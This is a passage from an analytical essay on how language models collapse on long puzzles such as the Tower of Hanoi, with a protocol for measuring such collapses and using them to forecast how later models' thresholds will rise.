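Easier questions about the same family helped narrow down the cause. Models could reliably say how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total, whatever the numbers. So they could read the numbers, add them up and follow simple family relations. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did better on the original question, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of that question and of similar ones.

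A limit on computation can't explain these swings, because the calculation was equally hard every time, but training data might. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from zero to strong results after further training on the problem. However, the researchers did not know how often each pair of numbers appeared in GPT-4's training data, so they could not show that its failures were on the rarer pairs.

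Nezhurina and colleagues argue that their method is cleaner than Apple's, because making a puzzle larger also makes it longer and harder. That is true, but their method uses only one size, so it can't locate a threshold. A test for a threshold therefore needs several versions of the puzzle at every size. If accuracy differs as much between versions of the same size as between neighbouring sizes, a curve based on one version per size may show a collapse that has little to do with size.

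### How to run the check

The tester should work at sizes just below and just above the threshold, and change one thing at a time. The easiest change is to rename the pieces. In River Crossing, they can be called husbands and wives, actors and agents, or two invented words. The new names must carry the same information as the old ones. Raju and Netrapalli's random disk numbers failed this requirement because a disk's number no longer showed its size. The tester can check whether new names make each move harder by comparing step accuracy on a small puzzle under both sets of names.

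The tester can next reorder the puzzle by starting the tower on the second peg and asking for it on the first, or by listing the pegs and rules in a different order. A model that uses the method should handle these changes, but one that reproduces a memorised list of moves should fail early.

A stronger test is to invent a puzzle that is the Tower of Hanoi described in different terms. Suppose N numbered dials can each point to red, green or blue. They all start on red and must end on blue. The player turns one dial at a time, and can turn it from one colour to another only if no lower-numbered dial points to either colour. Each dial stands for a disk and each colour for a peg, so N dials also take at least 2^N - 1 moves, and the same program can check the answers.

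If a model collapses at eight disks and at eight dials, knowing the famous tower puzzle did not help it much. If it collapses at eight disks but at only four dials, it was relying on something it had learned about the tower, which could be the method or a memorised list of moves. The tester can then add the method to both prompts. If the model now reaches eight dials before collapsing, it had been missing the method.

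With an open model, the tester can also train one copy on puzzles with up to seven dials and another on puzzles with up to nine, keeping the total number of moves the same so that the second copy doesn't get more practice. If the second copy's threshold is about two dials higher, the threshold follows the training data. If both copies can solve puzzles with far more than nine dials, they have learned a general method. If neither copy improves, the tester should train for longer and include sizes that the model sometimes gets right before concluding that the model has reached a lasting limit.

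## Using a measured collapse in a forecast

A measured collapse describes what one model did under one procedure. Forecasting how later models will perform also requires knowing how far the threshold size shifts from one model to the next. Some readers of the Apple study saw that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved an eight-disk tower and concluded, without considering that shift, that language models in general had reached a limit.

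A model's accuracy curve can't show how quickly its successors will improve, because the same sharp drop could occur whether they improve quickly or not at all.

### How far a small improvement moves the threshold

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, one error spoils the whole solution, and each of three successive models makes a tenth as many errors as the one before. If errors are independent, the models perform as follows.

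| Model | Step accuracy | 1,000-step tasks solved | Length solved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| Second | 99.9% | 37% | 693 steps |
| Third | 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The error rate fell by the same factor from each model to the next, but success on the task seems to appear suddenly with the second model. The first model would more likely than not fail all of 10,000 attempts, while the second succeeds on more than a third of its attempts. The last column shows the steady progress, which on the Tower of Hanoi amounts to a little over three disks per model.

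Each time the length of task a model can finish doubles, its error rate per step has halved, so step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%. Each gain is half the size of the last, so, as Sinha and colleagues point out, someone who tracks only short tasks would think progress was running out even while the manageable length grows exponentially.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

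Researchers had already argued about such jumps before the Apple study. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and accuracy rose sharply from about 13 billion parameters.

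Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits had to be changed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scores, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

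The three models above show the effect. Their accuracy on whole solutions jumps from almost zero to 37% to 90%, while their accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, without a jump.

The jump can still be real. Someone who needs all 1,000 steps can get some use from the second model but none from the first. The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues still matters to a forecaster because a finer score can reveal progress before the first complete success. A tester who had recorded step accuracy for the first two models could have predicted the third model's result fairly well.

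Later work found jumps that remain even under finer, smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and improved after that. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine (2024) showed that some of these jumps can be predicted. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear without that training. Their predictions could reach models trained with up to about four times as much computing.

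Both kinds of jump can occur in a puzzle. If all the moves are about equally hard, step accuracy gives early warning. But if the model always gets one move wrong, as happened in Checkers Jumping, average step accuracy will barely change when a new model gets that move right. A forecaster therefore needs step accuracy at each position as well as the average.

### Thresholds of successive models

The clearest series of thresholds comes from the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, in which a model looks up numbers and adds them. They searched for the largest number of additions each model could do in one response with at least 80% accuracy. The third column below converts this number to 50% accuracy by assuming a constant error rate, which multiplies the length by ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1. The last column gives the tallest Tower of Hanoi that can be solved in no more than that many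 moves.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Steps at 50% accuracy, estimated | Equivalent tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | over 310 | 8 disks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 370 | 8 disks |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,190 | 10 disks |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1,340 | 10 disks |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 6,760 | 12 disks |

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. In those seven months, the longest solution that the best of these models could manage grew about twentyfold, which is only four more disks. The models come from different companies, so this growth reflects the best models available rather than one company's progress.

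The last column only converts units, and it can't replace a test on the Tower of Hanoi itself because an addition and a puzzle move are different work. But its values for R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are close to the sizes at which those models did fail on the puzzle. The column gives some reason to expect that GPT-5 would have got well past eight disks in the Apple test.

There is less evidence from the Apple puzzles themselves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several newer models with the same prompts. In River Crossing, Claude and most of the others often failed from the second level on, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable. In Checkers Jumping, several models failed as early as the second level, and GPT-5 Pro was the last to fail. But GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model overall, was among those that failed the fourth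 level of the Tower of Hanoi, so a model's rank on one puzzle is a poor guide to its threshold on another.

Those results are by difficulty level, which makes it hard to say how far any threshold moved, but Pushkin and Abbé report results by puzzle size. With their LEAD method, o4-mini reached 13 pieces a side in Checkers Jumping, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months later, still solved 80% of puzzles with 17. The solution length grew from 195 moves to 323, a modest gain next to the twentyfold growth in additions. GPT-5.2 also had more votes per move at the largest size.

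No one seems to have published accuracy by number of disks for GPT-6 Astra or the other strongest models of late 2026, so any claim about whether they still collapse at eight disks is a guess.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* reports a similar collapse in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models for which one has been published. Each model receives part of a hidden logical formula and 32 rows of data, and must work out the next term. To do this, it first has to cancel the effect of all the earlier terms on the data. The depth is the number of terms it already has.

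| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts. Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code at depth 255 were server errors. Without code, both models clearly fail at depth 127, but the study has no results for depths between 15 and 127. Their threshold could be almost anywhere in that range, and accuracy could fall gradually.

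The work in one step also grows with depth. On average, half of the earlier terms affect each row, and cancelling them in all 32 rows takes about 240 small checks at depth 15 and about 2,000 at depth 127. A forecaster who counted the next term as one step at both depths would mistake this more than eightfold increase in work for a collapse in step accuracy.

### Boundaries that are said not to move

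Some researchers report that different models collapse at the same threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems with an increasing number of branches. Accuracy fell to zero between 20 and 30 branches for all seven and stayed at zero up to 200. Qwen3 235B failed at the same point as Llama 3 8B, despite having about 30 times as many parameters. The study interprets this shared failure point as a sign of a limit in the models' architecture.

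That is possible, but the models may also share a failure point because they trained on similar problems, or because the test stopped them all in the same way, for example through an output limit or a strict answer format. Comparing models of different sizes is also a poor substitute for comparing successive generations. On the logic grids described earlier, a well-trained model with 4 billion parameters far outscored an older one with 405 billion. A series of models that differ mainly in size can therefore leave out most of what moves a threshold.

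The equivalence task of Zheng and colleagues shows how much a forecast depends on which models it includes. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning had a peak error rate above 90%, and so did its predecessor V3. A forecaster with only these two results, both from one company's models used without reasoning, would see no movement in the boundary. But Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers also classed as a non-reasoning model, had a peak error rate of about 22%, and turning on reasoning removed nearly all of V3.2's errors.

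Guo and colleagues' claim that architecture sets the Deterministic Horizon has the weaknesses discussed earlier, and it needs the same test. If they are right, the boundary should stay in about the same place when newer models from several companies use their full reasoning on the same problems, with the same scoring. None of these studies has shown that.

### A threshold measured in working time

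Puzzle thresholds are hard to compare because they are in different units, such as disks and pairs of actors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a common unit, the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the fitted curve described earlier crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which collapsed at eight disks, had a horizon of about 50 minutes on software tasks. METR found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

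A model's time horizon is a threshold size measured in the time a task takes a human, but success declines much more gradually around it than in a collapse. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. If accuracy follows the S-shaped curve that METR fits, tasks have to become about 220 times longer for success to fall from 90% to 10%. A forecaster can therefore expect a model to fail some tasks just below its horizon and complete some just above it.

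The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation of these data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the model has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. The puzzle calculations make the same assumption, but with a constant error rate per move instead of per minute.

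Under Ord's reading, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Its horizon would have to double about six more times before it was that reliable on 40-hour tasks.

This reading fits GPT-5 only roughly. It predicts an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes, a third of the 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's mixed results showed earlier. When difficulty varies in this way, models reach high reliability even later than Ord's formula predicts.

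The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the 2-to-30-minute range can make steady improvement look like a sudden acceleration.

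The latest figures are high and uncertain. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information for both figures, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

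A week is well beyond what METR could measure a few months earlier, when its results page warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. The November update added longer tasks. The results had also become more sensitive to the analysis as the older tasks became too easy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to one statistical setting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. An error of 20% is small compared with a doubling every few months, but the gap between a 16-hour horizon and a 40-hour one could depend heavily on a few long tasks.

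### What people inferred in June 2025

Marcus drew the best-known inference from the Apple study, which he saw as support for an argument about neural networks that he had been making since 1998. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he wrote that a system unable to solve a puzzle that a computer program solved in 1957 had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that nobody would "solve physics" with such a system. He still expected language models to remain useful for the next decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing.

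Marcus himself raised the main objection, that many people also fail with eight disks. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, so human failures don't excuse the same failures in AI.

Later results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the broader inference. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* cites this solution to a Millennium Prize problem as a sign that language models can combine what they know in new ways. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

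These results show that a model can fail a long mechanical puzzle and still do hard reasoning. This is possible because a mathematician, human or machine, can choose a short route, check a doubtful step and repair it, whereas the Apple test required hundreds of moves in a fixed order and gave credit only for a complete solution.

The mathematical results don't contradict Marcus's narrower claim that language models are no substitute for well-specified conventional algorithms. The circuit results support that claim, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both failed without code and succeeded with it. His ideal of a system that combines adaptability with exact computation resembles a model with a code interpreter. Proofs of famous theorems make his pessimism about AGI less plausible, but they don't establish what a model can do outside mathematics.

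Numerical forecasts can be scored more fairly than remarks about knockout blows. In October, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on other questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were slightly too high. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

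None of those forecasts was about puzzles, so Todd's scoring doesn't show whether the Tower of Hanoi threshold has risen. But forecasts that expected slow progress have recently done badly, which gives a forecaster who doesn't know the cause of a failure some reason not to assume by default that it will last.

Even a forecast that extended a measured threshold can be too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's 14 January forecast of METR's time horizon. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra chose 24 to allow for a recent acceleration, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

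If the working week in the November reports means 40 hours, the outcome was about 1.7 times Cotra's central estimate and at the 80th percentile, with a month of the year left. The estimate, based on a trend in thresholds, was too low but of the right order of magnitude. The January model's accuracy curve would have given no forecast.

### A protocol for using a collapse

The checks fit into eight steps. If a collapse fails any of the first three, the tester has to repeat the measurement. A failure at a later step is often more useful because it shows what the forecast should be about.

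1. Confirm that the items are valid. A solver must find a solution to every puzzle, the checking program must accept it, and a second run with the saved script must reproduce the main result. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows why the last condition matters. Earlier versions reported that GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got 7 of 11 problems right, but no saved script reproduced this and a new run scored 11 of 11. The paper withdrew the finding and blamed a probable fault in the test software.
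2. Take enough samples. The 95% interval should lie wholly above 50% at the size before the drop and wholly below it at the size after. With 25 attempts, that requires at least 18 successes on one side and at most 7 on the other. Where a puzzle has several versions of the same size, the attempts should cover them.
3. Fix the sizes in advance, along with the scoring rule and the level that defines the threshold. The collapse passes if the drop falls between neighbouring sizes on the list and accuracy stays low for the next three.
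4. Vary the output budget. The threshold should be the same with half the budget and with double, and few of the failures should be refusals or careless lists. If the threshold moves with the budget, the forecast should be about budgets. If the model gives up, the next round of training could change the result without any gain in ability.
5. Compare the curve with an error baseline. The tester measures step accuracy throughout the solution and multiplies the results. If whole-solution accuracy is clearly lower than this product, small errors at the measured rates are not enough to explain the collapse. If the two agree, the error rate is the quantity to forecast.
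6. Control for search and familiarity. The threshold should stay within one size when the prompt supplies an outline of the solution, and again when the puzzle appears in an unfamiliar form. A large shift in the first test means that the forecast depends on how well later models search. A large shift in the second means that it depends on what developers choose to train on.
7. Test at least three generations of models with the same procedure. Two thresholds always fit a trend, so the third is the first real check. The tester predicts it from the first two, using the logarithm of solution length, and passes the trend if the prediction falls within the measured interval. A model that solves every size gives only a lower bound.
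8. Repeat the test with the tools that people would use in practice. If the collapse disappears, the forecast applies only to models without those tools.

Solution length is the better measure in the seventh step because steady improvement tends to multiply it by a constant factor over equal periods. If the three invented models that collapsed at 7, 9 and 11 disks came out six months apart, their solution lengths would be 127, 511 and 2,047 moves, quadrupling every six months and doubling every three. On the Tower of Hanoi, the doubling time is the time it takes to gain one disk. In Checkers Jumping, doubling the solution length would increase the number of pieces by only about 40%.

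### The forecast that the Tower of Hanoi supported

Applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's collapse in the Apple study, the protocol gives a mixed result.

| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items | Every tower has a solution, and the program accepts any legal one | Pass |
| Samples | 25 attempts per size | Pass |
| Sizes | Neighbouring sizes around the drop, but no published plan | Probable pass |
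| Budget | One budget only; an eight-disk list fits easily | Incomplete |
| Error baseline | Steeper than a constant error rate; no direct measurement of step accuracy | Incomplete |
| Search and familiarity | A simple rule gives every move; no unfamiliar version of the puzzle | Incomplete |
| Generations | One | Fail |
| Tools | None allowed; models could write a program that solved 15 disks | Fail |

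Marcus estimated from Apple's graph that Claude's accuracy at seven disks was a little under 80%. A constant error rate per move would turn 79% at seven disks into 62% at eight, but Claude's accuracy at eight was near zero. The collapse was therefore real and steeper than the longer list of moves alone would explain, but the study gave no basis for predicting how the next model would do.

In June 2025, the result therefore supported a firm forecast that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would keep failing at eight disks and above when asked to write out the whole solution without tools. For later models, it supported only the expectation that the threshold would rise if they made errors less often.

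A forecaster who wanted a date needed a rate of progress from another source, and METR's seven-month doubling time for software tasks was already public. If the length of puzzle solutions had grown at that rate, the threshold would have risen by about 1.7 disks a year, from eight disks to about ten by June 2026. A sensible range would have been wide, perhaps 9 to 12 disks, because the rate came from software tasks. The Apple study's output limit would have been too small for a 13-disk solution anyway.

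GPT-5's 2,176 additions suggest that the upper end of that range was the better guess, and that the best models may have reached it within months. Without a disk-by-disk test of newer models, nobody can score the forecast properly. The collapse gave no reason to predict that a model with a code interpreter would fail at any of these sizes.
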